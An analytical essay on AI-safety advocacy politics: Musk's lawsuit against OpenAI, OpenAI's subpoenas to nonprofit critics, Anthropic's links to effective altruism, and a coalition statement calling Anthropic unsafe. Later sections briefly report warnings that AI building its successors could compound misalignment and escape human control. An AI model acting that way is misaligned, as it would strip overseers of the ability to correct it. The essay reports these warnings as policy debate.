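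The partisan split matters most for work with legislators, because they come from both parties and there are few votes to win. In the spring of 2025, a friendly connection to Musk might have got a group a meeting in a Republican office and lost it one in a Democratic office. After Musk and Trump quarrelled in public in June, the connection was awkward in both for a while. A group that had adjusted its account of Musk to suit its audience would have had to change it within a week. FLI could have told either office that Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 and, from July, that its experts had given his company a D.

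## Musk's lawsuit and the subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years as a nonprofit, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He also asked the court to block a restructuring that would have moved control of OpenAI from its nonprofit board to a for-profit company. OpenAI answered that Musk was trying to hurt a competitor. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) called his February 2025 offer of nearly $100 billion a "fake takeover bid".

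Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt the restructuring before a trial. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, which would have legally bound OpenAI to use them for their original purpose. But she offered an early trial on the question because of the public interest in it, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. At the jury trial in Oakland in spring 2026, Musk acknowledged that no contract had set terms for his donation. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he testified, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026).

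After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took two hours to agree that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge thought he might struggle to win an appeal, because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact and the jury had "a substantial amount of evidence". The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises.

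Many AI safety groups cared about those promises for reasons unrelated to Musk. They thought a nonprofit board was more likely to stop a dangerous project than a board answerable to investors. But anyone who made that argument in Musk's lawsuit would be supporting his case.

### Musk on the witness stand

Musk testified first and presented himself as a defender of humanity. He said AI could end up "killing us all" if people seeking profit controlled it. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, did not dispute that AI was dangerous. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Savitt suggested that Musk worried more whenever somebody else was in charge, and questioned Musk's image as "the paladin of safety and regulation".

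Savitt drew most of his material from Musk's own company, xAI. Musk agreed that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk". Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he then answered "Yes" when asked whether xAI suffered from that risk. Savitt also asked why Musk had not disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

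Savitt then asked what Musk knew about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card. "Why would it be a card?" Musk asked, although xAI publishes such documents too. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* lists this exchange among his worst moments, along with Savitt's reminder that Musk had once called OpenAI's safety team "jackasses".

The judge kept much of this subject out of the trial. Fortune (2026) reported that she told both sides not to discuss AI's danger to humanity and remarked that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands". She allowed only limited questions about xAI's safety record. Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial live, were disappointed not to hear about Grok's "MechaHitler" posts in open court.

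Savitt's questions did more damage to Musk than to his legal argument. Musk's complaint was that OpenAI had raised money as a charity and then become a business, which he described as "having your cake and eating it too". He had not claimed that every AI company must be a nonprofit, and his complaint could be valid even if he was a hypocrite. But news coverage focused on whether Musk was sincere, and groups that had hoped for a public hearing about OpenAI's duties instead got several days about his character.

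### Encode's brief

Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI safeguards, filed an amicus brief in the case in December 2024, long before the trial. An amicus brief is a written argument from someone who is not a party to a case but wants to help the court decide it. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15, and by 2025 it had three full-time employees.

Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supports only "the part" of Musk's request that sought to stop the restructuring, a limit stated in its title. Encode argued that the restructuring would weaken two safeguards: OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another developer and help it instead if that was the best way to make advanced AI safe, and the nonprofit board's power to take emergency action in the public interest. A for-profit company would have to balance such steps against its investors'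 interests.

Encode's (2024) press release included supporting statements from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, neither of whom mentioned Musk. Hinton said that OpenAI had received tax and other benefits as a nonprofit, and that letting it abandon its promises when they became inconvenient would send "a very bad message".

Reporters made the story about Musk anyway. Gizmodo's headline was *Godfather of AI Throws Support Behind Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. SiliconANGLE's *Encode and the 'godfather of AI' join Elon Musk's bid* (2025) described Encode as "joining forces with Elon Musk". The press release had made this easy because it mentioned Musk only in the name of the case and left out what Encode thought of him and whether he paid for its work. A sentence on each would have given reporters something to quote.

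Twelve former OpenAI employees tried to file a similar brief in April 2025, but the judge rejected it because she did not find it helpful for the decision she had to make. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood "to lose a lot of money" if Musk won, which makes it harder to doubt the group's motives.

### Seven nonprofits and a sheriff's deputy

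During 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and either side in a lawsuit can send one to an outsider who may have evidence. If the outsider objects, the sender must persuade a judge to enforce it.

One evening in August, a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he was sitting down to dinner with his wife. Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, was travelling when his roommate texted that a man was at their door in Oklahoma with legal documents. The Midas Project had helped publish The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on the company's change from nonprofit to business. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas. Besides Encode and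 the Midas Project, they were the consumer group Ekō, FLI, the San Francisco Foundation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI).

*OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reproduces all nine requests that OpenAI made to Encode. Several were about Musk, including whether he had helped to found Encode, given it money or coordinated with it. Others went much further, asking for the name of every donor, with amounts and dates, all documents about OpenAI's governance, and everything Encode had on SB 53. The California legislature was still considering that bill, which would require developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

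OpenAI's requests were broad enough to include correspondence with lawmakers, journalists and former employees, though it did not ask for this specifically. Calvin said he would have had to hand over private messages he had sent to California legislators and former OpenAI staff. Johnston said that complying would in practice have revealed everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring, including reporters, congressional staff, former OpenAI employees and members of the public. The OpenAI Files drew on confidential conversations with some of those former employees.

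Most of these groups had no part in Musk's case. Michael Page, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI and had since campaigned with several of the groups, pointed out that LASST, the Midas Project and Ekō, which had all campaigned against the restructuring, had not filed briefs. The San Francisco Foundation had organised a petition asking California's attorney general to block it. The requests to Encode named FLI as well as Musk, Meta and Mark Zuckerberg, presumably because Musk gave FLI money in 2015. Encode therefore had to answer questions about its dealings with FLI.

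### OpenAI's explanation

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the complaints on X in October 2025. He wrote that Encode had sided with Musk while its funding was not "fully disclosed", which "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI", according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). In a later post, Kwon applied the same reasoning to groups that had filed nothing, because they had campaigned for the same outcome as Musk. He called subpoenas "a routine step in litigation" and said the request for "all" documents about SB 53 was standard wording that lawyers on both sides then negotiate down.

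Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, accused the advocacy groups of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. She wanted to know whether their backers owned shares in OpenAI's competitors. The backers in question included Dustin Moskovitz and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, both investors in Anthropic, according to Al-Sibai's *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI*.

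O'Leary's question deserved a better answer, because a group that says "Elon Musk does not fund us" has not said whether it takes money from Moskovitz, the field's largest donor. Legislators might reasonably also want to know that when deciding how much weight to give the group's advice.

The subpoenas were a poor way to find out who funded OpenAI's critics. OpenAI could justify asking about Musk, because it had accused him of harassment in its counterclaims, but Page argued that a company has no general right to learn who funds its critics. He added that Encode's brief already contained funding information. Encode's emails about SB 53 would not have contained a list of investors, either. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how the requests were relevant to the lawsuit, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the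 nonprofits' legal fees. He compared the subpoenas to Musk's own lawsuits against nonprofits that had criticised X.

The litigator Ray Seilie gave the best defence of OpenAI's motives. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* (Belanger, 2025) reports his argument that a company bent on harassing Calvin could have made him answer questions under oath for a full day. OpenAI asked only for documents, which suggested to Seilie that it sincerely suspected a connection and was looking for it. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen thought the subpoenas were "100 percent intended to intimidate". The journalist Timothy Lee, who had never seen a company behave like this in 20 years of covering such cases, suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon did not offer that explanation and defended the requests as normal.

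Some of OpenAI's own people objected. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him using what was already public and should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He considered the affair a lesser scandal than the contracts that had silenced former employees, a mistake he said OpenAI had quickly corrected. The former board member Helen Toner criticised the company's "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" while praising some of its safety work.

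Musk reposted Toner's criticism and added that "OpenAI was built on a lie". Belanger reports that almost 30 million people saw his post, compared with about 570,000 for the start of Achiam's thread. Musk had become the most prominent promoter of the nonprofits' complaint, after they had spent a week insisting that it had nothing to do with him.

### How the groups answered

The groups all denied that Musk was behind them, but some had much better evidence than others.

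| Group | What it had done about OpenAI | Evidence of distance from Musk | What it said about its money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Filed a brief on one part of Musk's motion and worked on SB 53 | Said it had never spoken to him | None came from Musk |
| Midas Project | Published The OpenAI Files and organised an open letter | Had publicly attacked xAI | None came from Musk; under $75,000 in the previous year |
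| Ekō | Ran a public campaign to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission | Had campaigned for his removal from government | More than 70% came from small online donations |
| CANI | Backed a California bill that threatened the restructuring | Denied any link | Its denial left open who did pay |

Ekō had the strongest evidence of its independence from Musk. Earlier that year it had put up a billboard in Times Square showing him grinning in a crown, and had called for his dismissal from the Department of Government Efficiency. Before the subpoena arrived, it had also told OpenAI where its money came from and that it campaigned against Musk. Johnston's group, the Midas Project, had said that Musk ran xAI so badly that he made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison". Johnston wrote that he would gladly have answered a simple question about Musk's money with "man I wish". When Kwon described the Midas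 Project as "suddenly newly formed", Johnston replied that it was 19 months old.

Encode's position was more awkward because it had supported Musk on one point. It refused to hand over any documents, saying that Musk did not fund it. A donor list on its website would have answered Kwon's main question without conceding that he was entitled to the rest. Encode could still have protected its correspondence with legislators and whistleblowers, who had much more to lose.

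CANI's case shows how a group can draw suspicion when nobody knows who is behind it. In spring 2025 a lawyer for OpenAI suggested that CANI was echoing Musk's arguments, and Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025) reports that CANI denied any link. Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) reports that OpenAI, after trying to subpoena CANI, complained in July to the state agency that polices lobbying, alleging that CANI had broken the rules and hidden ties to Musk.

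OpenAI was suspicious of CANI partly because its chair, an LSAT teacher named Jeffrey Gardner, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* reports that OpenAI called him a "prop" for hiding an opponent's "true identity". The company's owners were an elderly couple who had named it after their street, which used to be called Tesla Street. "Elon doesn't know anything about it," they said. OpenAI made the mistake, but a public list of donors would have given its lawyers better evidence to investigate. Some donors would have had good reason to stay off such a list after seeing what happened to the groups OpenAI had already noticed.

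A record of criticising Musk did not prevent subpoenas from OpenAI's lawyers. They subpoenaed Ekō despite its explanation, and the San Francisco Foundation even though it had told OpenAI's representatives in person, months earlier, that it had no relationship with him. The record was more useful with reporters. Belanger's headline described OpenAI's critics as people "who also hate Musk", and she could cite the billboard and Johnston's old insult as evidence. It is hard to say how much sympathy this added, since three employees facing a company worth $500 billion would have received some anyway.

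### What it cost them

The Midas Project suffered the most unusual harm. After the subpoena, Johnston applied for insurance against legal costs, and every insurer turned him down. At least one told him it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field, "and that's another way of constraining speech." This is his account, and nothing suggests that OpenAI foresaw the refusals. Even so, a one-person watchdog without insurance has to think harder about publishing its next report.

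Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. But he told the San Francisco Standard that he was spending much of his time dealing with lawyers and answering reporters' questions about allegations he called "silly and false". If OpenAI had meant to make Encode's work harder, he said, "I'm not gonna lie and say it didn't have any success." He also kept quiet about the worst of the demands for weeks because he did not want a fight with OpenAI to distract legislators from SB 53. Governor Newsom signed the bill at the end of September, and Calvin published his account in October.

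Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, complained that the more exciting subject of the subpoenas distracted people from asking who would control OpenAI's charitable assets.

The courts gave the groups some encouragement but little protection. In August 2025 a judge who had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's takeover bid said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" (evidence-gathering) that OpenAI was attempting. The judge was referring to OpenAI's demands in general, and the dispute with Encode seems to have ended without a ruling. Encode sent a written objection, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon later said that Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the documents and refused to provide others. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," he wrote. If so, other small nonprofits that receive such subpoenas will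 have no decision in Encode's favour to cite.

### Agreeing with Musk on one point

Lawyers routinely separate a legal point from the person who raises it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also filed an amicus brief in Musk's case, and Page joked that he expected OpenAI to subpoena her next. People didn't take her for an ally of Musk, because they know what an attorney general does and who pays her salary. Few people know what a small nonprofit does or who funds it, so they are more likely to judge it by the people it associates with.

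The brief had a clear downside for Encode and an uncertain benefit. It led to headlines about Encode joining forces with Musk and gave Kwon his best argument. Staying out of the case might not have spared Encode a subpoena, since OpenAI also subpoenaed groups that had filed nothing. The judge mentioned the public interest, the subject of Encode's brief, when she offered an early trial, but she may well have reached the same view without the brief.

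Relying on Musk to bring the case was the larger risk. Encode could choose its own arguments, but it had no say over when he sued or what he said on the stand. His claims failed because he had waited too long to sue, which left the question Encode cared about unanswered.

Other critics of OpenAI used the lawsuit without joining it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who oversees charities in the state, had made a deal that allowed OpenAI to complete its restructuring. On 6 May 2026, during the trial, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations wrote to ask him to reopen that deal. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) explains that the coalition based its request on evidence emerging from the trial. The members could make this request without defending Musk's motives, and regardless of whether he had sued in time.

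## Anthropic, from trusted ally to public target

OpenAI's lawyers wanted to know whether the company's critics had backers who owned shares in a competitor. Some had backers who owned shares in Anthropic. Effective altruists provided some of Anthropic's first funding and many of its early staff, and for years many people in AI safety saw it as the leading developer most like themselves. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and many scientists, campaigners and technologists declared that it was "not a safe AI company".

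### Investors, staff and friends

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic early. Bankman-Fried's FTX later bought about $500 million of non-voting shares. All three men were also major donors to AI safety, so a nonprofit that had never dealt with Anthropic could still be tied to it through a donor.

People often ask Tallinn why he invests in AI if it worries him. He thinks most of them wrongly assume that without his money the companies would not exist or would move much more slowly. Well-known founders have no trouble raising funds, and without him Anthropic would probably have turned to venture capitalists. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. But he accepts that criticism of his investments is fair under functional decision theory, which holds that people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do.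 A rule that lets all worried investors buy shares might change a good deal, even if a single investor's purchase may change nothing. Tallinn mentioned that Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic.

The personal ties are as close as the financial ones. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, once advised Open Philanthropy. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can in theory exercise significant control over the company. In 2025 its trustees were Zach Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA); Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky co-founded; and Kanika Bahl, whose charity had long received money on GiveWell's recommendation.

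Some of the trust in Anthropic rested on promises it may never have made. Several early supporters believed it had promised not to push the frontier, meaning it would not build models more capable than its competitors' models. Critics who think it broke its word cite Moskovitz as one person who had that impression. A sceptic replied that an impression, or even a hint, is much weaker than a commitment, and that people in AI safety, including some at Anthropic, may have heard what they hoped to hear. A funder who had asked for the promise in writing would now have either a written promise or a clear refusal.

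By 2025 people had begun to expect money to flow the other way, from Anthropic's staff to the movement. One effective altruist guessed that sympathetic shareholders might own $5 billion to $30 billion of the company, or more. The estimate soon looked low, since the shares the seven founders alone have promised to give away were worth $112 billion at the IPO price.

Another member of the movement thought this prospect created a conflict of interest. Organisations might criticise Anthropic too little, criticise OpenAI too much or skew their policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. A policymaker who learned about the money could reasonably expect them to prove that it had not influenced their advice, which is hard to do in a technical field that changes every few months. He expected OpenAI to use this against the movement if people started listening to it, and OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary later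 did so.

He tentatively proposed a barrier between donors with a stake in Anthropic and the staff who choose grants. That would help where a funder already holds shares, but it would do less for a research group that hopes for a donation from an Anthropic engineer in 2027, because the barrier would not remove that hope.

### "A bit of an outdated term"

In 2025 Anthropic's leaders seemed to be distancing themselves from effective altruism. When Wired asked Daniela Amodei about the movement, she answered, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism." She added that she didn't identify with the terminology and had the impression that "it's a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

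Readers quickly compared these answers with the public record. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th. Amodei had written a guest post for GiveWell's blog, and his sister had said on a podcast that he was a fan of GiveWell in 2007 or 2008. Her 2017 wedding page read, "We are both excited about effective altruism". The head of CEA sat on Anthropic's trust.

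Individually, the answers are not clearly false. A person can stop identifying with a movement, and whether it is a "theme" of a company is a matter of judgement. But "I'm not the expert" is modest to the point of misleading from someone whose husband co-founded two of the movement's best-known institutions. Together, the answers gave Wired's readers the impression of only a slight acquaintance with the movement, which an online search would show to be wrong.

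The effective altruist who compiled much of the record criticised Anthropic for being evasive, arguing that a company that avoids a harmless question about its friends gives people less reason to believe it when the question concerns a dangerous model. The critic had no objection to the Amodeis rejecting the label and did not want Anthropic to present itself as part of the movement, but suggested it could say that many people at Anthropic are motivated by the movement's principles.

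A second critic argued for candour on tactical grounds, saying that people who answer evasively accept the hostile premise that the connection is shameful, which makes it look worse than a plain yes would. Someone who had left effective altruism could say so and explain what had changed. This critic thought hardly anyone outside the movement cared about it, except a few people looking for guilt by association. Another participant disagreed, saying that many people in Silicon Valley disliked the movement because of Bankman-Fried and because they believed, wrongly in his view, that it was behind the attempt to remove Altman.

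Candour was the better choice on either view, so the disagreement matters less than it seems. If few people cared about the link, Anthropic had little to lose by admitting it. If its neighbours in Silicon Valley did care, they were also the people most likely to know about it already, because they knew who had worked where and who had married whom.

One of Anthropic's defenders, an employee who identifies as an effective altruist, called the quotations "pretty misleading" in isolation and said he would not have made those statements himself. But he thought it very hard for anyone to look good when a journalist searches their public statements for the most damning ones. He described the company as far closer to effective altruism than almost any other large firm, but much less close than a typical effective altruist charity. He also pointed out that many of Anthropic's fiercest opponents belong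 to the movement, so the association has not been purely a benefit.

Others defended the right to avoid labels, since people who adopt a label tend to end up defending everything done under it. One reader answered that this caution is easy for the individual but harms everyone else. After FTX, many capable people stopped mentioning their ties to effective altruism, which left the movement with fewer members that outsiders would admire. A company that recruits from the movement but never mentions it adds to the problem. But another reader thought Anthropic had given the movement a lot in return, through its safety research and the fortunes its early investors had made.

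Readers also argued about the wedding page. Some thought quoting it was a low blow in any professional setting, and one who recruits for effective altruist organisations said candidates had turned down senior jobs for fear of having their private lives picked over on the forum. Others replied that they were criticising what she had chosen to tell journalists, because it contradicted what she had said in her personal life, and that someone with so much power should expect the scrutiny. The pledge list and the trustees' names were enough to support the critics' point, and citing only those would have given nobody grounds to call them cruel.

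Anthropic has shown that it can answer an awkward accusation with evidence. In October 2025, it responded to claims made that year that its models were unusually politically biased by publishing a statement that cited two studies, one from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, and one from Stanford. It also conceded that no company's model is perfectly balanced in every reply. If Anthropic had addressed effective altruism the same way, naming the trustees and saying what its founders now believe, its critics would have had little material to compile.

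### The MisAnthropic Statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement* goes much further than accusing Anthropic of evasion. It alleges that the company "races to build" self-improving AI before anyone else, despite its own warnings that such AI could escape human control and put too much power in too few hands. It also says that Anthropic uses its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The introduction concedes that Anthropic's competitors are in the same race, but says the statement singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and profits from that reputation.

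About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). Five days later, more than 1,000 had signed, as CAIS's newsletter reported in *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

CAIS was slightly coy about its own part. The statement's website names no organiser, though its contact addresses belong to CAIS. In its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS said it had "joined a rare coalition". Less than a week later, CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, and his co-authors wrote in the newsletter that CAIS had led the statement. Reporters had worked this out on the first day, so the vagueness misled few people. Still, a group that accuses a company of misleading branding should describe its own role exactly.

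### Building what it warns about

Anthropic's documents support most of the charge about self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI. Before selling shares in the United States, a company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, describing its business and risks to investors. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic's S-1 had more than 90 pages of risks, including "existential risks to humanity". In a later version, the company added that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that sentence in *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), called it "highly scary" and took it as a real warning.

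Anthropic had been just as blunt in June, when it wrote that the rare misalignment in present models, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intend, could compound as models build their successors "until we lose control of them". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, quoted this passage with delight in *Anthropic calls for an AI pause over safety concerns*. Its head, Maxime Fournes, asked what it meant that the maker of the most powerful model was "now calling for a pause". Anthropic's proposal was more cautious than the headline. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the company wanted the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", with the whole industry slowing down. Five months later, Fournes signed the statement against Anthropic.

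Anthropic both issues the warning and builds the technology. Whether it "races to build it first" depends on its motives, which are harder to document. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports CAIS's argument that Anthropic presented self-improvement to stock market investors as a core advantage. That is stronger evidence than the risk warnings, which a company has legal reasons to include whatever it intends. Anthropic could answer that it would slow down if its competitors did, but a company can sincerely want everyone to stop and still race until they do. The June proposal is therefore weaker evidence against the charge than Anthropic's admirers might suppose.

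### The promise to pause

The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges concerns its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will adopt as its models become more dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitments to pause even if no other developer did. Futurism wrote that the change "flagrantly" contradicted the company's reason for existing.

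When Anthropic announced the change, it said an "anti-regulatory political climate" had made the laws it wanted unlikely to pass. It also said that if it stopped alone, it would fall behind other developers and do little to reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety replied in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* that this reasoning is self-reinforcing, because each developer loosens its commitments to keep up, which speeds up the others and gives them a reason to loosen theirs.

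The signatories are right that Anthropic weakened an important pledge. Only an unconditional promise to stop requires a company to sacrifice anything when its competitors carry on. But "quietly" is a poor description of a change that the company announced and explained, and that was widely reported. The word better fits some earlier changes. Critics had already accused Anthropic of removing, without openly acknowledging it, commitments to plan for pauses, to define the next level of danger before training models at the current one, and to keep strong protections against insiders who might steal a model. The statement gives no dates or examples, so a reader who checks only the famous change will conclude that its signatories exaggerated.

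Anthropic has also been imprecise. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson replied that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The company cited its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and said its scaling policy set out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. The reply did not mention the news from February that the company no longer promised to pause on its own.

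### Which regulation, and for whom?

The lobbying charge is the hardest to check because the statement names no bill. Its phrase "self-serving regulation" also covers two opposite complaints, that the rules Anthropic wants are too weak and that they are too strong. CAIS accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, while Guillaume Verdon, a signatory who founded the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, fears that Anthropic will lock other developers into safety requirements.

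Verdon's complaint resembles one from 2025, when David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as 404 Media reported.

Anthropic's record in California gives each side some support. In July 2024 it asked legislators to narrow SB 1047, a bill Hendrycks had helped draft, partly by removing the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After legislators amended the bill, the company told Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, without quite endorsing it. In 2025 it endorsed the lighter SB 53. A critic could call this a campaign for rules that Anthropic already follows. A supporter could answer that most of the industry opposed SB 1047 outright, and that enacting a weaker bill does more good than having the governor veto a stronger one.

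Other critics in AI safety allege that Anthropic lobbied against making policies like its own compulsory, and that it misdescribed the RAISE Act, a similar bill in New York. One of them supposed that the company had explained each of these decisions to its employees and convinced them. That may well be true, but people outside the company cannot assess explanations given at staff meetings.

The same argument applies to the $40 million that Anthropic gave to Public First Action. The ban on using the money to influence elections removes the crudest objection, but even a well-meant campaign for regulation may help Anthropic against smaller competitors, because a company of its size can more easily afford any rule that costs every developer the same amount. CAIS could have made the charge checkable by naming one bill and one amendment that Anthropic had asked for. But it would then probably have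 lost Verdon, who would be very unlikely to sign a complaint that a safety bill was too weak.

### Anthropic's case for staying in the race

Dellinger's Gizmodo article on the statement, *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (2026), quotes no reply from the company. Anthropic's general argument is that other developers will build very powerful AI whatever it does, so it is better to have a cautious company among the leaders, where it can study dangerous models, set an example and influence the law.

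Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signatories, took this case seriously in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He admitted he was not sure what someone who cannot stop the race should do, but argued that anyone who chooses to build superintelligence because others will build it anyway takes on a greater duty to "change the circumstances". By his account, Anthropic's leaders do not behave like people who believe what they say about the danger.

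Soares's best example is a television interview from September, in which Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares writes that Amodei instead discussed Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic, a claim Coxon denied almost at once. According to Soares, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Soares is an opponent choosing his evidence, and one interview is a small sample. Yet Amodei's answer has the same fault as his sister's remarks about effective altruism. Investors could read about existential risks in the company's S-1, while television viewers heard something much milder.

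Anthropic can fairly say it has tried to change the circumstances. In July 2026 it was at odds with much of the industry, partly over open models, whose weights anyone can download. Even so, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported, a letter that month called for the government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Axios took the letter as a sign that Anthropic's main worry was spreading to the other labs. Around the start of December Amodei published a second essay on pacing the frontier, which *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as a five-part plan for legislation, together with steps Anthropic had already taken alone. Those steps answer Soares better than the plan does because they do not depend on Congress, though they do not restore the promise to pause.

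### Mathematicians, accelerationists and an xAI co-founder

Constantin quotes Hendrycks as saying, "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," and the names displayed on the statement's website support his claim.

| Signatories | Examples | Interest an outsider might suspect |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety campaigners | Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Holly Elmore of PauseAI US | They want AI development to slow down or stop |
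| Accelerationists | Guillaume Verdon | He wants fewer rules and runs a technology company |
| Supporters of open models | Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Joseph Jacks of OSS Capital | Their businesses benefit when companies give models away |
| People with a history at xAI | Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder | xAI competes with Anthropic |
| Writers and AI ethicists | Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild, Rumman Chowdhury | Many have long-standing complaints about the whole industry |
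| Eminent scholars | The economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the mathematician Peter Scholze | None obvious |

Anthropic cannot dismiss the statement as one faction's grudge, because its signatories include both Verdon and Émile Torres, a philosopher whom Dellinger calls perhaps the most prominent critic of Verdon's movement. The statement also helps groups accused of working for Anthropic. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who described such accusations in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) two months before he signed, can now point to his signature in reply.

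But the value of a long list of names as evidence depends on what the signatories know. About a dozen of the roughly 90 people shown on the site are mathematicians, including three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in their subject. Their signatures show that distrust of Anthropic has spread well beyond AI safety. They have no visible stake in the outcome, but they are probably no better placed than any other careful reader to judge what the company asked of a legislative committee. The signatories who have tracked Anthropic's policies for years are mostly campaigners with an interest of their own.

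The statement's broad support also depended on what it left out. Dellinger thought CAIS had kept the text "so vague that just about anyone can feel comfortable" signing it. Yet Nathan Lambert, the founder of Trillium Labs and an advocate of open models, declined to sign because it was "too strong for my taste", although he agreed that Anthropic was seeking power and failed to acknowledge the risks it created. Both reactions make sense, because the statement harshly criticises Anthropic's character but doesn't specify what anyone should do. It urges people to "reject" the company's attempt to amass power without explaining what that would involve for an investor, an engineer with a job offer or a senator.

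Reporters found it easier to write about rival interests than about the charges. Dellinger's headline credited the accelerationists with a campaign that an AI safety group had organised, much as headlines in 2023 credited Musk with FLI's letter. The article says that some signatures "should probably be accompanied by an asterisk", and discusses Verdon and Babuschkin at length. It notes that Verdon had also accused Anthropic of being behind the removal of Nvidia's chief executive, a claim for which there is no public evidence.

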